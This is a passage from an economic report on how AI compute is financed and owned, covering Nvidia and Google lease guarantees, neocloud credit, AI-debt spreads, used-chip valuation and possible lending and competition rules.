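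## Whether guarantees from Nvidia and Google widen access to compute

Investors accepted a four-year lease at Hyperion because Meta backed it. A small cloud company that wants to rent chips to start-ups for a few months at a time has no such tenant, and investors give little weight to its own promise to repay. Chip suppliers have started to offer such companies their own backing. Nvidia has promised some neoclouds that it will rent any chips they cannot rent to others, and it also guarantees data-centre leases and buildings. Google has guaranteed leases at sites run by two bitcoin miners. These promises could make new owners less dependent on the hyperscalers, or could make them depend on the guarantor instead.

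### Why small clouds get stuck

A neocloud needs a lender, a customer and a landlord, and each usually wants the others to commit first. According to Nishball and colleagues, the lender wants a signed customer with a high credit rating, the customer wants proof that the neocloud can pay deposits on the servers, and the landlord wants both. A long contract with a hyperscaler solves all of these problems at once. Renting to fifty start-ups for six months each would not solve them, because no start-up would be obliged to keep renting into the third year of a five-year loan.

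The start-ups would pay more, at least at first. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis put the rent for Nvidia's GB300 chip at about $6.75 an hour on contracts of up to a year, compared with about $4.00 on a six-year contract. But nobody can promise a lender that the higher rent will last.

### A floor under the rent

Nvidia's promise typically lasts six years. If the neocloud can't find customers, Nvidia will rent the chips at a price agreed in advance, and lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit rating instead of the neocloud's. In return Nvidia takes a share of any rent above that floor. Nishball and colleagues use a first-year floor of $3.68 an hour and a 40% share for Nvidia:

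neocloud's income = $3.68 + 60% × (market rent − $3.68), if the rent is above the floor

At a rent of $6.75, the excess is $3.07. Nvidia gets $1.23 of it and the neocloud keeps $5.52 in total. The same formula gives these results at other rents:

| Market rent per hour | Neocloud without the guarantee | Neocloud with it | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $6.75 | $5.52 | Gains $1.23 |
| $5.00 | $5.00 | $4.47 | Gains $0.53 |
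| $3.68 | $3.68 | $3.68 | Nothing |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $3.68 | Loses $1.18 |

In the last row, the neocloud would stop looking for customers and rent to Nvidia, which would pay $3.68 for computing worth $2.50. Nvidia could use the chips for its own research, so its actual loss might be smaller.

The floor drops each year and averages $2.36 over the six years, which Nishball and colleagues put at the low end of what neoclouds will negotiate. A neocloud that had to rent to Nvidia throughout would repay its loan, but its shareholders would earn nothing or lose a little. The guarantee therefore protects the lender much more than the owner, who still has a strong incentive to find other customers. In the SemiAnalysis model, an owner who finds them on short contracts earns about 25% a year. Without the guarantee and Nvidia's cut, the owner would earn about 41%, but few lenders would fund the cluster.

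SemiAnalysis advises lenders in this market and sells many of the tools it says they need. The arithmetic in its article is easy to check. The assumption that short-term rents will decline only gradually deserves more doubt, because the 25% return depends on it. So far rents have risen. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that rates for the company's B300 chip had increased by more than 60% since the chip's introduction, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

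Guarantees could widen access mainly by leaving neoclouds free to choose their tenants. Meta decides what runs on the chips behind CoreWeave's cheapest loans, whereas a neocloud with a guaranteed floor can rent its chips to a university for a few months and then to a start-up. Nvidia designed the programme partly to encourage such short rentals.

### What happened to CoreWeave's agreement

Accounts of an earlier Nvidia promise to CoreWeave seem to conflict. In September 2025 CoreWeave told investors about an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that sounds like a backstop: until April 2032, Nvidia would have to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. In December 2026 CoreWeave's finance chief, Agrawal, described a $6 billion "interruptible" contract. He said CoreWeave had fully interrupted it and given the capacity to other customers, and that it had no data-centre capacity backstops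 with Nvidia, according to MarketBeat.

Both accounts can be true if Nvidia agreed to rent CoreWeave's spare chips only until other customers wanted them, because during the shortage other customers wanted all of them. It is less clear whether CoreWeave could still rely on Nvidia to rent spare chips if demand fell before 2032. "Interrupted" suggests that the agreement is paused, while "no backstops" suggests that it has ended, unless Agrawal meant only guarantees on buildings. If it has ended, CoreWeave was insured against weak demand only while customers were easy to find.

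### The $500 billion memorandums

Nvidia cannot guarantee every customer's chips itself. On 10 August 2026 it announced memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up "financing platforms" that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that special-purpose vehicles would borrow against chips and lease them to Nvidia's customers, much as Valor's vehicle does for SpaceX.

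Nvidia says it may support up to 25% of a project by guaranteeing part of the equipment's future value. Suppose a vehicle buys a $1 billion cluster, and the tenant fails with $750 million of the loan unpaid. If the chips sell for $400 million, the lenders are $350 million short. A guarantee capped at 25% of the cost would pay $250 million, and the lenders would lose the remaining $100 million. Nvidia presents the lenders' exposure as a strength, arguing that investors with money at risk will judge each project for themselves.

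The investors seem to want less risk than that. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*, a Wall Street Journal article from November, reports that they were pushing for guarantees above 25%. Their precedent was Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. It had guaranteed about 85% of a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic in June, and a little under three quarters of a later $63 billion financing.

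The announcement was preliminary, and everything depended on final agreements, according to the press release on Brookfield's website. The Journal's sources said that the memorandum was a few pages long and did not commit the firms to raise any money, and that the $500 billion figure "isn't meaningful". Three months later the platforms had not deployed any capital, and nobody expected the first deal before 2027.

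Since August, some of the same firms have signed their biggest known deal with SpaceX, an established owner of compute, though nobody has described it as part of the programme. On 24 October an entity managed by Apollo made a binding commitment to buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips and related equipment and lease it to SpaceX for a little over five years. Funds associated with BlackRock and KKR also made commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*. Elon Musk credited SpaceX's investment-grade rating and its revenue from rockets and satellites, and warned that neoclouds without such businesses were finding it harder to borrow.

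### A guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee also serves a very large customer. SB Energy, majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the value of nine buildings with 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, up to $105 billion. It had considered guaranteeing the whole site for about $250 billion, but its shares fell when the Journal reported the talks.

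Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, stresses that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. This is mostly right, although Nvidia also mentions "defined portions of lease and power payments" in its own explanation. But a failure by OpenAI would trigger the payment. If OpenAI stopped paying, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price. If it found none, it would try to sell the data centres, and Nvidia would cover the gap between the proceeds and the guaranteed minimum. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia, though a bankrupt OpenAI presumably couldn't.

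The guarantee takes effect for each building when it opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. As of November, Nvidia had made no payments on any of its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that the deal shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's plans.

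Nvidia could gain more direct control if OpenAI defaulted. According to *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026), Nvidia could then take over the lease, require SB Energy to find another tenant, or start a sale. It would have a large say over who used the leased capacity, which is more than twice the total power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. None of the known terms lets Nvidia decide what OpenAI runs while OpenAI keeps paying.

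### Google's guarantees

Google began making similar promises in 2025, on a smaller scale. TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, bitcoin miners with land and power connections, both signed ten-year leases with Fluidstack, a neocloud without a strong credit rating. Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf and up to $1.4 billion of those to Cipher if Fluidstack failed to pay. In exchange, Google got warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf and 5% of Cipher.

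Lenders could then finance the buildings on Google's credit. This brought two new landlords into the market and helped a small cloud grow, so access widened in a sense. But Google is the largest owner of AI compute and has its own cloud business and frontier lab. Each guarantee also gives it a financial interest in data centres, which a count of its chips would not include. Google's guarantees are therefore very unlikely to weaken the hyperscalers' position, whatever the effect of Nvidia's.

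Google's stakes are too small to give it control of either company. It has more influence as a guarantor, because the leases would have been hard to finance without it and Fluidstack will need a guarantor again for its next site unless its credit improves.

### When circular financing does harm

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees customers who then buy from that supplier. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in a lab. The lab uses the money to rent compute from a neocloud, which spends it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's investment has come back as revenue, and so far nobody outside these three companies has paid for anything. The investment worked like ordinary start-up funding if the lab later sells $2 billion of subscriptions, but if the lab never finds customers, Nvidia has in effect bought its own chips and reported a sale.

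Lending to customers is an old practice and often harmless. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* compares the financing platforms with GMAC, the former lending arm of General Motors. A carmaker's loan to a driver with a steady job does not create a false impression of demand, because the driver repays it with wages earned elsewhere. By the same test, the Ohio campus is sound if OpenAI's users eventually pay for it. Fortune (2026) likewise calls the project a test of whether AI can earn enough outside revenue.

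Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular because, it says, OpenAI will pay the lease. But whether the deal is circular depends partly on where OpenAI gets the money. Nvidia had publicised nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs by August, according to Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that Nvidia has also discussed financing OpenAI's purchases of chips for the campus.

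Nvidia's high profit margins also give it less reason than a bank to screen customers. If $70 million of a $100 million project goes to Nvidia for equipment, Nvidia earns roughly $52 million at its recent gross margin of about 75%. If it guarantees 25% of the project and the customer fails completely, it pays $25 million and is still $27 million better off than without the sale. Lenders have no profit from the sale to offset their losses. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else and avoided the $25 million loss, so its incentive to back weak customers is greatest when demand for its chips is low.

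Guarantees can also hide a change in price. Ben Thompson, who writes about technology strategy, calls Nvidia's support "in a certain sense, a price cut" (quoted in Roytburg 2026, *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*). A guarantee leaves the list price unchanged and goes only to buyers Nvidia picks, whereas an open price cut would reach every buyer and lower Nvidia's reported revenue. Guarantees also make future demand depend more on credit conditions, as the analyst Felix Wang told Brush and colleagues.

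Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thinks the platforms make circular financing less of a concern because other investors would supply most of the capital. He is right as long as those investors rely on their own judgement of the customer. The more they insist on guarantees, as they did this autumn, the more they depend on Nvidia rather than the customer for repayment.

### Many buyers, one guarantor

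Nvidia has a reason to want more buyers because Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips that compete with its own, while neoclouds don't. In Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, the analyst Daniel Newman calls neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on large customers who won't build rival chips. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest in loosening the hyperscalers' hold on compute.

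Nvidia's sales have shifted towards buyers other than hyperscalers. These buyers accounted for $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The growth rates in the same article imply that their share rose from about 31% to 44% in a year, although it fell by about one percentage point in the last three months. Guarantees can explain only part of the increase, since neoclouds were growing quickly before Nvidia offered many guarantees. Some of the chips these buyers purchase also end up serving Microsoft and Meta.

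The guarantees have gone mostly to one lab. Nvidia's maximum exposure was $118 billion in October, and the Ohio campus accounted for $105 billion (89%) of that. In July, only $3.5 billion backed the leases of cloud companies. Nvidia separately reported $32 billion of commitments to neoclouds in October, down from $36 billion three months earlier. If all $32 billion were promises to rent chips at an average of $2.36 an hour, it would cover about 260,000 chips for six years, compared with the roughly 1.5 million chips Nvidia expects the Ohio campus to hold.

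Nvidia also gains influence over the neoclouds it helps. It already asks for their customer lists before it allocates chips, and it owns shares in some of them, including a stake in CoreWeave of just under a tenth at most. Under the August plan, the six financial firms would submit allocation requests to Nvidia. Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) expected rivals to complain that the platforms would lock customers into Nvidia's products and keep capital away from its competitors. When chips are scarce, a guarantee affects who gets them much more than how many are sold, so it can help a small cloud, but the guarantor's choices also matter a great deal.

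A start-up that wants a thousand chips for six months is probably better off with a neocloud backed by Nvidia than with one that rents everything to Meta. Nvidia apparently has no say over the start-up's work, and it earns more when the neocloud finds a customer willing to pay a high rent. The arrangement is less attractive to anyone worried about a veto over compute, because a neocloud built around Nvidia's chips and credit can't quickly replace them, while the hyperscalers at least compete with one another to supply labs.

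Nvidia can also scale back its guarantees. Its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026, and Kress told analysts days later that the company would be more selective. It would prioritize "land, power, and shell", meaning sites, electricity connections and buildings, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). Marc Rowan, the head of Apollo, warned that without Nvidia as guarantor, "access to capital for a large number of neoclouds is going to disappear." Rowan's firm wants Nvidia to bear more of the risk, so he may be exaggerating. But shares in the neoclouds Nebius and IREN rose more than 10% overnight when Kress confirmed that some support would continue.

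## Whether a credit squeeze would leave fewer owners, and what lending rules could change

Rowan was talking about neoclouds that want to borrow more. In a credit squeeze, when lenders cut back or charge much higher rates, neoclouds could also lose chips they already own, and the hyperscalers might buy those chips cheaply. Much depends on the cause of the squeeze. If lenders become nervous while labs still want every chip they can get, owners with signed contracts keep collecting rent and can wait it out. If demand for AI falls, tenants stop paying, and chips come up for sale just when few companies need more of them.

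### Why central bankers worry about the links

Economists who study financial stability are more concerned with who owes money to whom than with who owns the chips. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its June annual report, describes the hyperscalers' spending as a contest in which each company expects only a few winners and so spends heavily to be one of them.

A simplified contest shows why this leads to overspending. Suppose five companies compete for $1 trillion of future income, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. If four of them spend $160 billion each, the fifth does best by also spending $160 billion, which brings it $200 billion and a gain of $40 billion. If all five had spent half as much, each would still have received $200 billion and would have gained $120 billion, but a company that cut back alone would have won a smaller share.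 If the income turns out to be only half as large after each company has spent $160 billion, each loses $60 billion.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which would make a third of the spending excessive. These estimates depend on the assumption that a few winners take most of the market. The paper's model includes debt and the stakes that companies hold in one another, and its bad scenario combines a 50% drop in AI's productivity with a partial withdrawal of financing. The paper also finds that one company's failure spreads further when the network of companies is more concentrated, so concentration could make a bust worse as well as result from one.

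The June report is particularly critical of secrecy. Chipmakers, hyperscalers and labs are connected through private deals whose terms are "typically poorly disclosed", and the BIS warns that companies may have pledged the same asset more than once, though it gives no example. If Birch, the imaginary neocloud, pledged its chips for an $80 million loan, pledged them again to another lender for $50 million, and the chips then sold for $40 million, the first lender would take all the proceeds and the second would get nothing from the sale.

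Five months earlier, in January, Aldasoro and two other BIS economists were less worried, writing that the risks "appear moderate". AI-related investment was about 1% of American GDP, half the increase in IT investment during the dot-com boom. Private credit funds had lent AI companies over $200 billion, but these were only about 5% of the average fund's loans. Even so, the end of earlier investment booms had cut economic growth by more than a percentage point on average, and the dot-com bust had done the most damage even though that boom was fairly small.

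The January figures help to estimate how much a bust could hurt the economy, but they are little help in predicting which owners would fail. The June report is more useful for that because it covers who depends on whom. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also quotes Zhang Tao, the BIS's Asia-Pacific representative, as saying that a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the money comes from funds with less oversight than banks.

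### The autumn sell-off

On 5 November 2026, after the Democrats won the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Investors feared the Democrats would restrict data centres. 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), which relays research by Goldman Sachs, puts the loss in market value at more than $3 trillion.

Bond investors were already uneasy about how much the industry was borrowing. The five hyperscalers had sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week. Their combined free cash flow had turned negative in the third quarter, and Goldman thought some were borrowing early for 2027 in case investors became less willing to lend.

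The sell-off affected borrowers very unequally. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* compared the spreads on their bonds in early December with those of three months before. The last column applies each increase to a new $10 billion bond:

| Borrower | Median rise in spread, in percentage points | Extra interest a year on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 | $15 million |
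| Chipmakers | 0.30 | $30 million |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 | $118 million |
| Oracle | 1.78 | $178 million |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 5.57 | $557 million |

Spreads also depended on the tenant, rising by 0.61 points for a data centre leased to Amazon and by 2.90 points for Galaxy's Helios campus, which is leased to CoreWeave. The Helios bonds, sold in July at 9.875%, yielded 13% by 5 November, according to CNA's *AI debt faces pressure as Democrats prepare to take over Congress*.

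The squeeze was selective. *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that spreads on investment-grade bonds in general rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%. The weakest corporate borrowers paid over 12 percentage points more than the US government to borrow.

If these differences last, ownership could become more concentrated even if no company defaults. Four hyperscalers could keep buying chips at almost the same cost as before while smaller competitors slowed their purchases. According to MarketBeat, CoreWeave's Agrawal said the parent company needed less than $5 billion of new capital to fund its existing orders for 2027, provided it signed no more contracts. On that estimate, CoreWeave could get through a difficult year by growing more slowly, but its share of the world's compute might shrink.

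### Who has promised to pay

By the end of October, the five hyperscalers had committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years, according to a Bloomberg count cited in IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. About $1.3 trillion of this was for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta had committed more than $800 billion, nearly half of it for data-centre leases that had not yet begun, some with payments spread over 30 years. The total includes some unrelated spending, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon.

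Alphabet and Meta are among the most profitable companies in the world, yet both now have negative free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. This doesn't necessarily mean they are in trouble, because they can reduce that spending by ordering fewer chips next year. But rent on a 30-year lease is hard to stop paying, so hyperscalers that turn more of their spending into long commitments can cut less if AI disappoints.

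Most of these commitments do not count as debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, including Nvidia, compared with roughly $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets.

Anthropic has promised far more relative to its size. Its compute commitments rose from $895 billion to $900.9 billion in a filing of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year from the end of September, when Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If its compute bills stayed at that level and its revenue covered only its other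 costs, Anthropic could pay them for about two years.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could well earn that much, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its suppliers are building capacity for customers it does not yet have.

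If it fell short, some suppliers would suffer much more than others. Google and Amazon could use their chips for their own services or rent them to other cloud customers. Lambda, which expects about $41 billion from Anthropic, is much smaller and has no such alternative. The BIS also worries about the engineering and construction companies that build data centres, because their finances are comparatively weak and a pause in building would hurt them immediately.

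### What happens when a tenant stops paying

Broadcom's latest deal with Anthropic shows how the losses might spread. In October, three banks and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the amount outstanding − sale price of the equipment, if that is above zero

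If Anthropic defaulted with $50 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $16.25 billion, and they would lose the remaining $13.75 billion.

A lab short of cash would probably take other steps before a sale. Under a March agreement, Anthropic can make up to $42 billion of its lease payments to Broadcom in notes that convert into shares. If the notes converted, Broadcom would own part of a struggling customer. If Anthropic still went bankrupt, an American court would normally let it keep operating and choose which leases to continue. Anthropic would have good reason to keep paying for the chips that serve its customers and give up the ones it uses for research. A failed lab might therefore release only some of its compute.

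When the borrower is a neocloud, the lenders may be able to take over the whole business, as they could with CoreWeave's subsidiary. But a bank or an insurer cannot run a cluster alone. It would need engineers, a contract with the landlord and a supply of electricity, so it would probably hire CoreWeave or a competitor to run it. A default could therefore give the chips a new owner, such as Blackstone, while the same staff kept running them. The new owner would also need a customer to rent the chips, and in a crisis it would probably prefer a hyperscaler.

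### What a used chip is worth

Lenders have arranged their loans so that they rarely need to know what the chips are worth. Wing searched the contract for CoreWeave's August loan and found no provision for appraising the chips or estimating what they would sell for after a default. Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus excludes Nvidia's own hardware.

Estimates that a used cluster fetches 30% to 70% of its original price are based on few recorded sales. The broadest public record that Wing found covers 10,911 used data-centre chips sold over three years for $26.3 million in total. That is about $2,400 each, so most were probably much older or cheaper models than the H100. By contrast, Manheim, whose auction prices guide American car lenders, handles more than five million transactions a year.

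Companies also disagree on how quickly chips lose value. CoreWeave writes them off over six years and Nebius over four. After three years, a chip that cost $30,000 would be worth $15,000 in CoreWeave's accounts and $7,500 in Nebius's. Investors who expect the boom to end badly, such as Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, think chips are useful for only two or three years.

Rents are a better guide, though they have varied widely. Wing reports that the hourly rate for a chip fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. Suppose a used chip costs $1 an hour to run and has three years of work left. At a rent of $3.50, close to what CoreWeave expects for renewals in 2027, its future income is worth about $53,000 to a buyer who wants a 12% annual return. At $1.70, it is worth about $15,000. Halving the rent cuts the chip's value by almost three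 quarters because running costs stay the same.

CoreWeave reports price rises of 30% to 50% on renewed contracts for Nvidia's Hopper chips and its older Ampere chips, which date from 2020. This is decent evidence against a two-year lifespan, although CoreWeave needs to reassure its lenders. The first large contracts, signed in 2023 and 2024, start to expire in 2027. If customers renew them at good prices, lenders will learn that old chips can earn money during a shortage, but not what the same chips would fetch in a glut.

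### Who could buy

The four stronger hyperscalers could easily afford to buy all the AI chips CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips would cost about $13 billion, a fifth of what the five hyperscalers borrowed in that week in autumn.

Google would be the obvious buyer for any TPUs that Anthropic gave up. According to UA.News, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Google already has the software and engineers to run TPUs, and a use for them. A default by Anthropic could therefore increase the share held by Google, already the largest owner, and Google might be able to set the price.

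Nvidia's chips would have more potential buyers. Meta might take over the clusters it already rents from CoreWeave, which would change the owner but not who decides what runs on them. Neoclouds with cash, SpaceX, and the investment firms that already lend against chips could also bid. Nvidia might rent many of the chips under its guarantees to neoclouds.

The hyperscalers might not want to spend their money on old chips. If demand for AI had fallen, they would have idle chips of their own and leases they could not cancel. A forced sale at a very low price, which economists call a fire sale, is most likely when the natural buyers are in the same trouble as the seller. The low price would then favour buyers from outside the industry, or universities that could not afford a cluster before. If credit became scarce while demand stayed high, the hyperscalers would be eager to buy, but fewer neoclouds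 would be forced to sell.

Even if Google bought every chip CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025, the concentration index would rise by only about 215 points, to at most 1,565, which is below the regulators' threshold of 1,800. That increase would understate the effect of losing CoreWeave as a supplier to smaller customers, because Google might keep the chips for itself instead of renting them out.

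### Who ended up with the fibre networks

The telecoms bust of the early 2000s is a useful test of the claim that giants absorb failed companies' assets. New companies had borrowed heavily in the 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. The established local telephone companies had steady income from their customers, much as Google and Meta have from advertising. These are five of the best-known networks that failed:

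| Network | Bankrupt in | First new owners | Owner at the end of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | 2002 | Its creditors, under the name MCI | Verizon, from 2006 |
| Global Crossing | 2002 | Singapore Technologies Telemedia and creditors | CenturyLink, through Level 3 |
| Williams Communications | 2002 | The investment firm Leucadia and creditors | CenturyLink, through Level 3 |
| Genuity | 2002 | Level 3, a surviving fibre company | CenturyLink |
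| Metromedia Fiber Network | 2002 | Its creditors, under the name AboveNet | Zayo, from 2012 |

Four of the five networks ended up with established firms, Verizon and CenturyLink, which both grew out of local telephone companies. CenturyLink got three of them in 2017 when it bought Level 3, which had spent years acquiring failed and struggling competitors. Zayo, founded in 2007, got the fifth.

Most of these networks, however, went first to creditors and bargain hunters rather than to established firms. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of Global Crossing, which had listed about $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt. Verizon waited three and a half years after WorldCom's bankruptcy before buying the company for about $8.5 billion, by which time it had shed most of its debt.

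Fibre can stay in the ground for decades, so its new owners could wait for traffic to grow, and the consolidation could take 15 years. A chip that creditors seized in 2028 would be nearly worthless long before such a process finished. Buildings and grid connections are more comparable to fibre because they also last for decades. If AI follows the telecoms pattern, creditors and outside investors would own many of the chips for the rest of their short lives, while the hyperscalers gradually bought the sites. Five networks are a small sample, but they suggest that a slow takeover by the hyperscalers is more likely than a quick one.

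### Which rules would affect ownership

Better disclosure would mainly make the financial system safer. A regulator could require companies to list each large lease and guarantee with the other party's name, the earliest exit date and the most the company could lose. Investors would then see that Meta could lose about $46 billion on Hyperion. The commitments are currently hard to add up because, as Bloomberg found, the five companies report them differently. Fuller disclosure might make hyperscalers pay slightly more to borrow, but four of them paid only 0.15 percentage points more after a severe sell-off, so this would hardly slow their purchases.

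Disclosure would also help with the governance problem, because the same list would show who could cut off a lab's compute and how soon. The rule would have to cover large private companies too, since OpenAI has not yet had to publish what Anthropic published.

A register of collateral would deal with the risk of double pledging. American lenders already file public notices of their claims on a borrower's property, but these often describe the property in general terms, such as "all assets". Aircraft lenders use a more precise international register, which records claims by each aircraft's serial number. A similar register for AI servers would let a lender check for existing claims on particular machines. It would help neoclouds a little, because they borrow against chips and hyperscalers mostly don't.

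The effect on concentration could be larger if the register also recorded sale prices. Lenders currently rely on the tenant's credit rating partly because they do not know what the chips are worth. With several years of reliable prices, a bank might lend a neocloud half the resale value of its chips regardless of who rented them. The neocloud could then more easily serve start-ups on short contracts. But chip prices could still collapse, and cautious lenders would still offer less than they do against Meta's rent.

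Rules for insurers and private credit could become tighter or looser. The BIS wants lenders outside the banking system to face standards comparable to those for banks when they take similar risks, such as minimum "haircuts". With a 20% haircut, a fund that pledged $100 million of bonds could borrow at most $80 million against them. The BIS also wants much more detailed reporting of who has lent to whom.

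The case for such rules is reasonable. The European Central Bank tested how a severe shock to private credit would affect eurozone financial institutions and found that direct losses would be limited, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers and pension funds could lose more as the prices of other loans, bonds and shares fell. The BIS's March note adds that banks provide credit lines to special-purpose vehicles, so trouble at those vehicles could also reach banks.

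Stricter lending rules could entrench the hyperscalers if they simply made risky loans more expensive. Insurers' main investment accounts already avoid most debt below investment grade, according to Wing. If regulators required more capital against loans to weaker neoclouds, those companies would lose lenders first, while Alphabet could still sell ordinary bonds.

A limit on a lender's exposure to any one company might have the opposite effect. Suppose an insurer holds $1 billion each of Meta's own bonds, the Hyperion bonds and a CoreWeave loan backed by Meta's rent. On paper it has three borrowers, but it relies on Meta for repayment of all three. Banks already have to group borrowers that depend closely on one another when they apply such limits. If insurers and credit funds had to count all $3 billion as exposure to Meta, they would reach their limit sooner. They might then look for data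 centres with other tenants, or they might move their money to other industries.

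## Competition law and cloud regulation

Lending rules mostly affect who can afford chips, while competition law and cloud regulation govern how chip owners treat their customers and competitors. The mildest option for regulators is to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud company. Regulators can also forbid the company to favour its own services, block its deals with labs, or make it choose between renting out compute and building models. So far the EU and the UK have concentrated on the milder tools, mostly against Amazon and Microsoft and on behalf of ordinary cloud customers such as banks and shops.

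### Easier switching

Under the EU's Data Act, cloud companies can currently charge no more than their own costs for moving a customer's data out, and from 12 January 2027 the Act bans these fees for customers who switch providers. As ICLE explains, the Act covers every cloud provider and also requires them to remove technical and contractual obstacles to switching. Providers cannot require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch.

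TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees* reports that a customer who leaves a fixed contract early may still owe a termination fee. In the same article, the French cloud company OVHcloud says the bigger obstacles to switching are technical, such as data in proprietary formats. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, also think ending exit fees does little. They would rather see lawmakers address hyperscalers' product bundles.

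Exit fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out, are trivial for an AI lab. At a typical list price of 9 cents a gigabyte, a lab would pay $90 to move a model with 500 billion parameters (about one terabyte) and about $7,000 to move the model's 20 trillion tokens of training text. By comparison, Anthropic's minimum bill from Google is $121 billion.

A law that let labs out of such contracts would make it harder for neoclouds to borrow. If the lab renting from Birch, the imaginary neocloud, could leave early without paying anything, Birch's lender would charge much more interest or refuse to lend. Google could keep building with its own profits. The Data Act allows early-termination fees, so it mostly avoids harming neoclouds but also does little for a lab with a long contract.

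### Duties not to discriminate

A stronger rule would require a cloud company to fill the same share of each request for chips, including its own AI team's, and to offer outside labs the same price and delivery dates as that team. This would address the fear that owners use their chips to hold back competing labs. Suppose a company has 100,000 new chips, its own team wants 80,000, and outside labs want 120,000. Without the rule, the company might give its team all 80,000 and leave 20,000 for the outside labs. With the rule, each would get half of what it requested, so the team would receive 40,000 chips and the outside labs 60,000.

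Such a rule would be hard to enforce. If the price is $4 an hour for everyone, an independent lab pays it to another company, while the in-house team only moves money within its own. Buyers would also have reason to exaggerate their requests. If the in-house team doubled its request to 160,000 chips, its share would rise from 40,000 to about 57,000. A regulator would have to inspect the company's internal plans to know which requests were genuine. Britain's telecoms regulator faced a similar problem with BT, which competed with the phone companies that used its network. In 2005 the regulator got BT to agree to run the network through a separate division, Openreach.

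Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, argues that the EU could largely achieve "cloud neutrality" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its law on the largest digital platforms, or "gatekeepers". Cloud neutrality would require a cloud company to serve outside software firms on terms no worse than its own teams get. Manganelli sees a basis for this in the DMA's rule that gatekeepers may not stop users from switching between applications.

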